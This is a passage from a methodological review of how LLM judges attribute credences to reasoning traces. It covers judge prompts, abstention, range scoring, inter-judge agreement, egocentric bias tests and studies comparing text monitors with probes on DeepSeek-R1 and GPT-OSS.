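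Later steps can also affect the numbers the judge gives earlier ones. He and colleagues send the whole list of steps at once and tell the judge to base each number only on the current and previous steps, but this instruction doesn't remove the later steps from the judge's input. If the judge has seen that the bridge trace ends at 0.80, it may rate the opening "coin toss" at 0.60, which would make the reasoner's change of belief look smaller than it was.

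The alternative is to cut the trace at each point and start a new conversation with the judge, as Boppana and colleagues do with partial traces. This prevents the leak, but the judge has to read much more text. With ten steps of equal length, a single reading covers ten steps of text, while ten separate readings cover 55. With 300 steps, the figures are 300 and 45,150, so a researcher would normally pick a few points. Separate readings also add their own random errors to the estimated changes. Even so, a study of how belief develops should use them on at least a sample of traces, to check whether a single reading gives the same results.

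### Letting the judge abstain

Boppana and colleagues let their judge reply "N/A" when the text does not yet show which answer the model is moving towards, because a judge forced to choose might work out the answer from its own knowledge. They also warn it that models often review every option early on, so discussing an option is not a sign of favouring it. The judge should look for phrases such as "this is the best option" or "we can rule this out", and prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

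This suits their aim of finding when the text first reveals an answer, but it also affects the result. They compare the judge with probes and forced answers, which always pick an option. If "N/A" counts as a miss, a judge that answers "N/A" more often makes the same text seem to reveal the answer later.

The rule has a more basic flaw for attributing credence, because "N/A" could mean either that the text contains no evidence of what the reasoner believes or that it clearly shows the reasoner is undecided. A trace that says "it's a coin toss whether the bridge reopens" expresses no preference, but the right attribution is 0.50. Akke and colleagues' instruction to spread the probability handles this case well, but an even spread could also mean that the trace never mentioned the subject.

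Abstention can also make a judge look more accurate by removing the hard traces from its score. Suppose a judge's mean absolute error would be 0.05 on 40 clear traces and 0.20 on 60 obscure ones. If it answers them all, its error is 0.14. If it abstains on the obscure ones, its reported error falls to 0.05, even though it is no better at reading traces. A fair comparison replaces each missing estimate with one from a judge that has not seen the trace. If that judge's error on the obscure traces is 0.12, the combined error is 0.09. Abstention does help in this invented case, because the first judge's estimates on the obscure traces were less accurate than estimates made without reading them.

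### A number, a range or a distribution

A single number is the easiest response to collect and score against a stated probability, but it doesn't show how sure the judge is. A judge might answer 0.80 because it read "four chances in five" in the trace or because it is guessing from the word "probably".

A range makes this difference visible, for example 0.78 to 0.82 in the first case and 0.60 to 0.95 in the second. The instructions must say what the range means, because a reasoner can be vague too. If the trace says "somewhere between 60 and 80%", a judge could report that range while being quite certain what the reasoner thinks. Scoring also has to discourage ranges that are too wide to be useful. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the reference credence $c$ 90% of the time, a standard penalty is

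$$(u-l) + 20\max(l-c,\,0) + 20\max(c-u,\,0).$$

A range from 0.70 to 0.90 gets a penalty of 0.20 if it contains the reference and 1.20 if the reference is 0.95. A judge that always answers "0 to 1" never misses the reference but gets a penalty of 1.00 every time.

When a question has several possible answers, the judge can give a probability for each. This shows which alternatives the reasoner still considers plausible. Akke and colleagues require the probabilities to add up to 1. They rescale totals within 5% of that and otherwise ask the judge again, repeating the rule it broke. But they collect a separate distribution for each feature of an experiment, so the judge can't report that the reasoner favors a temperature of 100 degrees only with a particular ingredient. A researcher interested in such combinations has to list each one as an option.

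*Read Your Own Mind* obtains a distribution without asking for one. GPT-4o-mini replies with a single letter, and the researchers convert its scores for all the letters into probabilities $p_i$. They then summarise these by their *entropy*, a measure of how spread out they are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The spread may arise because DeepSeek is unsure of its answer or because GPT-4o-mini is unsure what DeepSeek will say, and we can't tell which from the entropy.

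Entropy also depends on how the probability is divided among the less likely answers. With natural logarithms, two answers with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 give an entropy of 0.50. One answer at 0.90 and ten others at 0.01 each give an entropy of 0.56. By this measure the second case is less certain, even though its leading answer is more probable. An answer's own probability is therefore a better basis than entropy for attributing a credence in that answer.

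### Agreement between judges

He and colleagues checked their main judge, GPT-4o, by comparing its scores with those of three other models and two people.

| Compared with GPT-4o | Problems | Scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater 1 | 20 | 195 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,834 | 24,921 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 283 | 2,015 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 373 | 1,688 | 0.75 |
| Human rater 2 | 18 | 173 | 0.72 |

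They conclude that bias in the judge is highly unlikely to explain their findings. However, the human raters had the same task as the models. If the instructions led GPT-4o to report its own opinion, they probably led the other raters to do the same. Two well-informed readers will often have similar opinions about whether an event will happen, whatever the reasoner believes.

A simple model shows how little agreement can reveal about accuracy. Suppose that each judge's attribution is $a = c + s + e$, where $c$ is the reasoner's credence, $s$ is an error that the judges share and $e$ is an error that each makes independently. If the three parts are unrelated and the judges' independent errors are equally large, then

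$$r_{\text{between judges}} = \frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad r_{\text{with the reasoner}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}},$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the corresponding part. Take a correlation of 0.78 between judges. With no shared error, each judge's correlation with the reasoner would be 0.88. If shared error made up half of what the judges have in common, it would be 0.62, and if it made up nearly all of it, close to 0. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that agreement sets a ceiling on accuracy and no floor.

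The human comparison is also small, because the first rater's 195 scores come from only 20 problems, about ten per problem. If two judges agree that one event is likely and another is not, their scores will correlate strongly even if they disagree about how belief changed within each trace. He and colleagues study those changes, so comparing the judges' estimates of each change would be a more relevant check.

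Akke and colleagues gave GPT-5.4's traces from one chemistry task to three judge models, and the correlations between GPT-5-mini and the other two were above 0.8. When they compared the attributed beliefs with the options that actually performed well, the beliefs were clearly overconfident, by the same amount for every judge. Despite this agreement, they could not tell whether the reasoners had overstated their beliefs or the judges had all read too much into them, and they suspect both. Answering that question requires a reference credence, which more judges of the same kind would not have provided.

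### An instruction that asks for both numbers

The following instruction template combines the safer choices for a claim with a yes-or-no answer. It is untested, so a researcher should try it on traces with reference credences before relying on it.

1. A language model wrote the text below while thinking about a claim. The text may stop before the model had finished.
2. The claim is: "At least one lane of the bridge will open to traffic before 1 June."
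3. Estimate the probability that the writer gave to this claim at the point where the text stops. Use 0 for certainly false, 100 for certainly true and 50 for equally likely either way.
4. Report the writer's belief even if you think it is mistaken. Do not work out the answer yourself.
5. Examining a possibility does not mean favouring it, and rechecking a step does not always mean doubting it.
6. Give your best estimate, then a low and a high figure that you are 90% sure contain the writer's probability.
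7. Copy the passage that best supports your estimate. If there is none, write "no evidence", but still give the three figures.
8. Now give the probability that you yourself assign to the claim after reading the text.
9. Reply on five lines labelled "best", "low", "high", "passage" and "own".

The opening describes the kind of writer the judge should expect and cautions against treating the last sentence as a conclusion. For a human forecaster, the opening should describe the person instead. The claim specifies one lane and a deadline because "reopen by June" is ambiguous. The question that produces the reference credence should use exactly the same words as the claim.

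The phrase "at the point where the text stops" matters because the bridge reasoner held 0.50 and 0.80 at different times. Defining 0, 50 and 100 prevents the judge from using 0 for "no idea", as in the hedge scores. Without the line about mistaken beliefs, a judge that disagrees with the writer might correct the error. An instruction cannot guarantee that the judge will set its own view aside, but it at least makes clear which number to give.

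The warning about examining possibilities comes from Boppana and colleagues. The template extends it to rechecking, which is only modest evidence that a reasoning model is in doubt. The range shows whether the judge is confident in its reading or guessing. The judge has to give a range for every trace, so it can't improve its score by skipping the difficult ones.

If the judge copies a passage from the trace to support its estimate, a person can check whether the passage concerns the right claim, and a program can confirm that the words appear in the trace. The copied passage does not prove that the judge based its estimate on it. The "no evidence" label distinguishes a trace that gives no evidence about the writer's belief from one that shows the writer is undecided. An undecided writer should get an estimate near 50, with a passage to support it.

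Asking for the judge's own probability as well as the writer's lets the judge report its opinion separately and makes confusion between the two easier to detect. In the bridge example, the right replies are 80 for the writer and 63 for the judge. If the two numbers are nearly identical on trace after trace, the judge may be reporting one opinion twice. The judge estimates the writer's probability first so that its own figure doesn't anchor that estimate. The first answer could still influence the second, so asking for them in separate conversations is safer when the budget allows. A further conversation that contains only the claim gives the judge's opinion before it reads the trace, which was 0.30 for the bridge.

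Fixed labels make the reply easy for a program to read. Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of responses because their program could not extract an answer or one of the confidence scores. When a reply is unreadable, a researcher can ask again, as Akke and colleagues did, and should report how many replies remain unreadable.

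## Separating the attribution from the judge's own opinion

The judge's attribution and the opinion it holds after reading the trace both depend on the trace, but they have different starting points. The difference is easiest to see in *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.50 corresponds to odds of 1, and a credence of 0.80 to odds of 4.

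By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor $K$, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The bridge reasoner moves from odds of 1 to odds of 4, so it treats the early deck and the remaining load test as evidence with $K = 4$. The judge starts at 0.30, or odds of 3 to 7. If it accepts all of this evidence as new and agrees about its strength, its own odds become

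$$\frac{3}{7}\times 4 = \frac{12}{7}, \quad\text{which is a probability of}\quad \frac{12}{12+7}\approx 0.63.$$

The attribution starts from the reasoner's own odds of 1 and multiplies them by 4, which gives odds of $1 \times 4 = 4$, or a probability of 0.80. It does not use the judge's odds of 3 to 7.

The judge's own opinion also depends on what it already knew and whom it trusts. Suppose the two facts in the trace each double the odds.

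| The judge's situation | The judge's odds after reading | Own opinion | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts both facts as new | 12 to 7 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Already knew that the deck was finished early | 6 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Believes neither fact | 3 to 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Defers completely to the reasoner | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the judge already accounted for the deck in its 0.30, so counting the deck again would be a mistake. In the third, the judge thinks the reasoner has its facts wrong, but the reasoner still believes them, so the attribution stays at 0.80.

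Doubts about the reasoner's candour should change the attribution. If the judge suspects that the reasoner writes "four chances in five" only to sound firm, the words are weaker evidence of what the reasoner believes, and the judge should lower the attribution. Doubts about the reasoner's evidence affect the judge's own opinion of the bridge instead.

The two numbers match when the judge defers, as in the last row, or when the judge and the reasoner start from the same odds and weigh the evidence the same way. They can also match by chance, as when a judge that starts at odds of 2 and already knows about the deck ends at 4, just like the reasoner. In all these cases, a judge that reported its own opinion would get a perfect score for attribution.

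### When the judge's opinion is useful evidence

*Egocentric bias* is the influence of the judge's own opinion on its attribution. Some influence is reasonable when the trace is vague, because people with similar information tend to reach similar conclusions. In the attribution formula, the judge's opinion of the claim can affect $P(c)$, the judge's expectation of what the reasoner believes.

The earlier trace ended with "it will probably reopen by June", and the attribution was 0.76 when the credences 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 were equally plausible beforehand. If the judge knows that nearly all such repairs finish on time and assumes that the writer knows this too, it might instead give the three credences prior weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which would raise the attribution to 0.80. This is a legitimate use of the judge's knowledge of repairs. But if the writer doesn't know how often such repairs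 finish on time, the judge has no reason to make this change.

A clear trace gives a judge little reason to make such adjustments. If a frank writer puts the chance at four in five, a pessimistic judge who attributes a belief of 0.70 has made an error. Clear traces give the cleanest evidence of bias, because with vague ones a researcher has to work out how much of the shift toward the judge's own opinion was justified.

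### Evidence from people

People tend to read a probability word as a higher number when the event is common. This could be a sensible inference, since a listener who hears that snow is "likely" in January may assume that the speaker also knows how often it snows then. It could also be a bias, if the listener is mixing in their own forecast. The experiments on common and rare events do not distinguish these explanations unless the listener knows something the speaker does not.

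*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* also cites Weber and Hilton (1990) and later studies in which people read the same words as a higher probability when the consequences were worse. The effect held even when the frequency of the event was constant, so shared knowledge of how common the event is cannot explain it. However, a listener might reasonably suspect that a speaker is softening bad news, so the effect need not come from the listener's own opinion.

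Research on the *curse of knowledge*, the tendency for what people know to interfere with their judgement of what someone else believes, tests the problem more directly. Birch and Bloom (2007) ran the main experiment, which Nutchanon Yongsatianchot repeats with language models in a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). In the version for models, Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister moves it to another container and then rearranges all four containers. The model is asked how likely Alice is to look first in each one.

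In Birch and Bloom's study, adults read a story in which Alice's violin is no longer in the blue container. Alice's belief is the same in every version, but one version tells the reader which container now holds the violin, and another says only that it is not in the blue one. Adults who knew the true location rated Alice as 11 percentage points more likely to look there. The figure rose by another 15 points when that container stood where the blue one had been, which made it somewhat sensible for her to look there.

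The 11-point figure is not settled. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) questioned whether adults show the bias in such tasks at all, and set out to estimate its true size with more data. The extra 15 points are also hard to interpret. A person might go back to the place where they left something, so the new arrangement could give readers a good reason for their answer as well as an excuse for it.

### Evidence from language models

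In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) compared people and models on a task close to attribution. They wrote sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the statement was from the speaker's perspective. The sentences used 14 uncertainty phrases, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely".

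One study first used 60 statements that nobody could check, such as that the speaker's boss owns a blue car. As the standard, it took the numbers that 94 people gave for the speaker's credence in these statements. A second group of 89 people then did the same for 60 easy trivia statements, half true and half false. Ten models judged both sets. If Sonia believes it is "likely" that New York is known as the Big Orange, her credence should get about the same number as if she believed it "likely" that her boss owns a blue car.

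The six models that best matched people's answers rated the speaker's belief 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true. Belem and colleagues report a much smaller gap for people. They also measured how often an answer would match that of a randomly chosen person in the first group. This agreement was lower for trivia than for uncheckable statements, by 0.9 points for people and by an average of 4.3 points for the ten models.

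The models' gap depended heavily on the phrase, reaching 49.5 points for "possible". A vague word gives the judge little evidence of the speaker's confidence, so the judge can rely more on expectations about what the speaker probably knows. Part of the gap may therefore come from a reasonable inference that most people know easy facts. But people could make the same inference, and their gap was much smaller.

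Larger gaps appeared in two further checks. With 400 statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a significant gap, from 5.9 points for OLMo 7B to 17.3 for Llama 3 70B. For three OpenAI models, Belem and colleagues also averaged over the numbers each model might have given instead of taking only the most likely one. This gave gaps of 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT.

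An overall error score can hide this bias. GPT-4's average error fell from 4.6 points on the uncheckable statements to 3.8 on the trivia. But this score compares a model's average answer for each phrase with people's, so answers that are too high for true statements can cancel answers that are too low for false ones. To find the bias, a researcher has to score true and false statements separately.

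These models are now outdated, so the results do not show how current models would perform. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites the finding but does not answer that question either, because it tests probability words on their own, without a speaker or a statement.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 15 models would acknowledge a belief that someone had just stated. The models read statements of the form "I believe that X", followed by the question "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. The models confirmed 92.1% of true beliefs but only 54.4% of false ones. When the false belief belonged to a third person, they confirmed 80.7%. The third-person case is closer to a judge's position, since the reasoner is usually someone other than the person asking. A later journal version covered 24 models. Science Media Centre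 Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* reports that the most recent ones still had difficulty with sentences beginning "I believe that", although they were over 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, repeated the first-person test with ten newer open-weight models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy was 28 points higher on true claims than on false ones for "I believe" and 50 points higher for "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower for "I seriously doubt". The reversal fits the idea that the models were checking whether the claim was true, because a model that does this will tend to deny that the speaker believes something false or doubts something true.

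The models' reasoning traces support the same conclusion. In a sample, about 43% of the traces consisted mainly of checking whether the claim was true. On false claims, those traces led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. That comparison alone does not prove that checking caused the errors, so Nguyen and Salim changed the instructions. The table gives the percentage of right answers on false claims.

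| How the user expresses the belief | No instruction | Told to fact-check | Told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

One added instruction removed a large share of the errors, so the models had mostly been answering the wrong question. This supports telling a judge not to work out the answer itself, but such an instruction doesn't fully solve the problem. Even with it, the models failed to acknowledge about one in five false beliefs that the user had stated in the sentence before, and well over a third for "vaguely remember".

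Nguyen and Salim also tried reducing each model's attention to the claim while it answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71% and hardly affected the model's ability to check the claims when asked. It had little or no reliable benefit in the other models, so for now it is not a general remedy. They did not test the leading commercial models.

Yongsatianchot's violin experiment included a stronger model, GPT-5, which assigned about 100% probability to the blue container in every version of the story, whether or not it knew where the violin was. GPT-4o-mini assigned only 12 to 35%, apparently because it was estimating where the violin might be instead of where Alice thought it was. GPT-4o did better when it knew the true location than when it didn't, which is the opposite of the curse of knowledge.

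GPT-5's result shows that a model can keep its own information out of a belief judgement, at least when the other person's belief is certain and easy to derive. A judge reading a trace has a harder task, because the reasoner's confidence may be 0.70, the wording may leave some doubt about that, and the judge may have its own opinion that is also hard to pin down. The violin story is also a variation on a famous type of test, and GPT-5 cited research on such tests in about half of its reasoning traces when Yongsatianchot asked it to predict how people would answer.

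Work on safety judges gives another reason not to rely on instructions alone. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe, and varied the definition of safety in the instructions. The models could learn from an explanation of an unfamiliar term, but they were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when a new definition conflicted with their own sense of what was safe. Judging safety differs from attributing a credence, but a model with a firm opinion about the bridge could have similar difficulty setting it aside when instructed to.

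### A test for egocentric bias

The amount of bias can be measured from a set of traces with three numbers for each one: the attribution $a_i$, the reference credence $c_i$ and the judge's own opinion before reading, $o_i$. The researcher then fits the equation

$$a_i = \alpha + w_c\,c_i + w_o\,o_i + e_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $e_i$ is whatever the equation fails to explain. Fitting it by ordinary regression gives the weights $w_c$ and $w_o$. An ideal judge has $\alpha = 0$, $w_c = 1$ and $w_o = 0$.

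Suppose a judge gives weight $w_c = 0.8$ to the reasoner's credence and $w_o = 0.2$ to its own opinion, with no constant, and the reasoner's credence is 0.70. If the judge's own opinion is 0.95, its attribution is $0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.75$. If its opinion is 0.05, the attribution is 0.57. The table compares this judge with three others.

| Judge | $\alpha$ | $w_c$ | $w_o$ | Attribution if its opinion is 0.95 | Attribution if its opinion is 0.05 |
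|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Partly egocentric | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Ignores the trace and reports its opinion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Uses too narrow a range | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The last judge is the one from the earlier scoring example, whose attributions rose only half as fast as the references. Its error here is large, but its own opinion doesn't contribute to that error. A low $w_c$ alone therefore does not show egocentric bias.

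The equation can also convert Belem and colleagues' results to values of $w_o$. If the models' opinions were about 0.95 for the true statements and 0.05 for the false ones, a gap of 7.0 points corresponds to a $w_o$ of about 0.08. The 17.3-point gap for Llama 3 70B corresponds to 0.19, close to the value for the partly egocentric judge in the table. These conversions are rough because the strength of the models' opinions is assumed.

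The test uses the judge's opinion from before it read the trace because a good trace also changes an accurate judge's opinion. Across many traces, strong evidence would raise both the reasoner's credence and the judge's later opinion, making it harder to tell which the attribution followed.

### A judge that reports its updated opinion

A judge may misunderstand its task and report its own opinion after reading, as some published prompts seem to invite. This mistake looks different from the cases in the table, because the judge does use the trace. The odds show what to expect. If the reasoner starts at credence $c_0$ and both accept the same evidence, then

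$$\text{logit}(c) = \text{logit}(c_0) + \ln K, \qquad \text{logit}(a) = \text{logit}(o) + \ln K,$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, and $a$ is the updated opinion that the judge wrongly gives as its attribution. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

$$\text{logit}(a) = \text{logit}(c) + \text{logit}(o) - \text{logit}(c_0).$$

If the reasoners all start near 0.50, the last term is close to zero. A regression on logits would then give this judge a weight of 1 on both the reference credence and its own opinion. A researcher who looked only at the first weight would conclude that the judge was reading the reasoner perfectly. This is a reason to run the regression on logits as well as on probabilities. Answers of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite logits, so they need to be moved slightly inwards first.

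### Why disagreement is essential

The regression can separate the two weights only if the judge and the reasoner disagree on some of the claims. If both have a credence of 0.70 in a claim, the judge will answer 0.70 whether it is accurate or partly egocentric. The same is true at any other value they share, so adding more traces on which they agree doesn't help measure the bias.

Near-agreement is almost as bad. With $n$ traces, the typical error in the estimated weight is roughly

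$$\text{SE}(w_o) \approx \frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_o\sqrt{n\,(1-r^2)}},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the unexplained part of the attributions, $\sigma_o$ is the spread of the judge's opinions and $r$ is the correlation between the opinions and the reference credences. Suppose that $\sigma_e$ is 0.10, $\sigma_o$ is 0.25 and there are 100 traces. If $r$ is 0, the typical error is 0.04, so a true weight of 0.20 would stand out clearly. At a correlation of 0.90, the error is 0.09. At 0.98, it is 0.20, as large as the bias itself.

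High correlations are likely when the judge and reasoner are similar models answering ordinary factual questions, because they tend to be sure of the same things. To make them disagree, a researcher can give the reasoner a misleading document, choose a reasoner that knows less than the judge, or use claims about which the judge has private information. Belem and colleagues created disagreement by having invented speakers express confidence in falsehoods.

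Even with enough disagreement, a positive $w_o$ has other possible explanations. The judge may have used its opinion as a reasonable guide to what the reasoner would think, as with "probably". To check this, we can add the question-only judge's estimate of the reasoner's credence to the regression. If the judge's opinion still has a positive weight, this explanation is less likely. Noise in the reference credence $c_i$ can also create a false positive. If $o_i$ correlates with the true credence, the regression attributes some of the true credence's effect to the judge's opinion.

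An experiment avoids most of these problems. The researcher gives two copies of the judge the same trace, but first tells one of them that the bridge has just failed its load test and that the reasoner did not know this. The reasoner's credence is the same in both cases, so the attributions should be too. Suppose the news lowers the judge's own opinion, before it reads the trace, from 0.30 to 0.05, and the attribution drops from 0.80 to 0.76. The weight on the judge's opinion is then $0.04/0.25 = 0.16$. This is essentially the design of the violin experiment, applied to written reasoning. The experiment needs no reference credence because it compares two attributions, so it can reveal bias but not whether either attribution is right.

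### Studies of the reader's own opinion

Some studies deliberately ask readers for their own opinion. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question and a model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also measured each model's confidence from its output probabilities, which the participants did not see.

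The participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had a ROC-AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People trusted the answers more when the model sounded sure. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them spot wrong answers. When the researchers kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's measured confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

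Steyvers and colleagues describe their calibration gap as the difference between a model's confidence and people's perception of that confidence, but their participants never estimated the model's confidence. Someone who reads "I am sure the answer is velocity" might think the model is 95% sure but, believing it is often wrong about physics, give the answer a 60% chance of being correct. That person has correctly read the confidence expressed in the text and disagrees with it.

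The two numbers were probably closer in this study than they would be in many others. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants knew little about the subjects, so they had few grounds for disagreeing with the model, and they chose its answer 82% of the time. Even so, a longer explanation may have made people think that the model was surer, or it may have persuaded them that the answer was right. Asking each participant both how sure the model seemed and how likely the answer was to be right would show which.

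Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, made the reader's opinion the training target so that a model would write paragraphs that leave readers with well-calibrated forecasts.

The training of their model, Llama 2 7B, had two steps. First, they sampled eight paragraphs on each topic and had another model, Claude, merge them into a summary. Claims that appeared in most of the paragraphs got confident wording, and rarer claims got less. Llama learned to write in the style of these summaries. In the second step, a program played the part of a reader and used each new paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question. The reward was

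$$R = \log f(x,z)_y,$$

where $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability that the simulated reader gives to the correct answer $y$ after seeing the question $x$ and the paragraph $z$. This reward is highest on average when the reader's forecasts match the true probabilities.

The method also worked with human readers. On about 1,000 trivia questions, their forecasts had an expected calibration error of 0.116 when they read answers from the model trained with this method, and 0.404 when they read answers from a model trained only to be accurate. Both models were about 60% accurate. The readers were unusually careful, since Band and colleagues had selected them from 117 applicants with two rounds of tests.

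Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer, so the readers' forecasts were closer to attributions than Steyvers and colleagues' trust ratings. When a paragraph contains a line such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", a reader following these instructions will often copy the number. But Band and colleagues scored the forecasts against the truth, not against what the model believes.

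Readers can therefore make well-calibrated forecasts while misjudging how strongly a model believes something. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.95 to each of 100 claims, of which only 60 are true. Training might teach it to write "60% confidence" beside every one. Readers who forecast 0.60 would be calibrated, but anyone who took 0.60 to be the model's credence would be wrong by 0.35. If the model instead wrote "95% confidence", readers could attribute the right credence to it, but those who adopted 0.95 as their own forecast would be badly calibrated. A test of attribution has to count readers who attribute 0.95 as accurate, because that is the model's credence.

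## How accurately judges read the traces of language models

Researchers disagree about how much a trace reveals of a model's confidence. *Read Your Own Mind* finds that the text reveals almost all of it, while Boppana and colleagues and Du and colleagues find that the text often does not show when a model settled on its answer or which steps led it there. These studies, and two more from May 2026, addressed different questions and used different kinds of trace, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

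### Confidence over a whole trace

*Read Your Own Mind* comes closest to a test of attribution. Its 270 questions came from five public datasets, and a little under half were mathematics problems. The reasoner was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek retrained to reason like its much larger R1. The researchers controlled how long it reasoned. With no reasoning, it answered 41% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong hardly better than chance (ROC-AUC 0.56). A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised these figures to 63% and 0.80. Its average confidence stayed near 95% when it was right and fell to about 80% when it was wrong.

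GPT-4o-mini, the separate reader, also improved. With about 3,400 tokens to read, it reached 0.841, against DeepSeek's own 0.851, and the scores it assigned had a rank correlation of 0.57 with DeepSeek's stated confidence. The researchers conclude that "almost the entire confidence signal" is now accessible in the trace.

The near-equal scores can't establish that, because two scores can be equally good at detecting errors while detecting different ones. Suppose that two thirds of the answers are right, and that each score follows one bell curve for right answers and a lower one for wrong answers, with the gap between them set to match the score's ROC-AUC. If the scores had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at about 0.32, because both tend to be higher when the answer is right. To reach 0.57, they would also have to correlate at a little under 0.4 among the right answers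 alone, and again among the wrong ones. A reader could not produce that additional correlation just by spotting mistakes. It suggests that GPT-4o-mini picked up something about DeepSeek's confidence, but far from all of it, and some of what it picked up may have come from recognising hard questions.

The figure of 0.57 may overstate or understate reading skill. DeepSeek was told to discuss its confidence as it reasoned, which made the reader's job easier, but the reader's score was an entropy, which is a poor stand-in for the probability of a particular answer. The experiment also lacks a proper question-only baseline. The correlation was low when the reader saw no reasoning, but in that condition DeepSeek had not reasoned either, so its stated confidence was nearly worthless. With 270 questions, chance alone would typically move each ROC-AUC by about 0.02, so the small gap between the two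 is not evidence of a real difference.

The researchers also conclude that the model has no inner record of its confidence and has to discover it by writing out alternatives. Their main evidence is how poor its stated confidence was without reasoning. But a model might hold information about its confidence that it can't express in a bare answer. Boppana and colleagues could often predict a model's eventual choice from its activations before it had written any reasoning. This doesn't show that the model knew how confident it was, but it does show that the text isn't the only source of evidence about what a model believes.

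### How far the text lags behind the answer

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (120 billion). The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly rewards recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read successively longer parts of each trace and named the answer the model seemed to be heading for. The researchers also used probes and forced answers to get predictions at the same points.

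On the MMLU questions, probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, while the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA, all three methods predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice poorly at first and improved together as the reasoning went on.

To put a number on this contrast, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and compared the slopes:

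$$\text{performativity} = \left|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}\right|.$$

Here each $\Delta$ is the average slope, which is roughly the accuracy a method gains from the beginning to the end of the trace. Suppose a probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 while a monitor's rises from 0.36 to 0.90. The gains are 0.10 and 0.54, so the performativity is 0.44. A high value means that the text improved the monitor's accuracy a lot but the probe's very little.

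| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The measure compares rates of improvement, so a monitor that stayed 0.30 below the probe throughout would score zero. DeepSeek-R1's 0.012 on GPQA therefore shows that the text and the activations became informative at the same pace, but not that the monitor could detect everything the probe could. The contrast between easy and hard questions is also less clear for GPT-OSS, whose figure for the hard questions is about half its figure for the easy ones.

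One objection is that the monitor could reply "N/A" and was told to prefer that to an early guess. In the example above, suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time when it names an answer, but abstains on 60% of the opening passages and on none of the complete traces. If "N/A" counts as a miss, its accuracy rises from 0.36 to 0.90 even though it gets no better at reading the traces. If it had to guess instead, and half of those guesses were right, its accuracy would start at 0.66 and the performativity would fall from 0.44 to 0.14. So the abstention rule could account for a large part of the measured gap. But it can't explain why probes did so well at the start of the MMLU traces, and the same rule applied to GPQA, where DeepSeek-R1's gap almost vanished.

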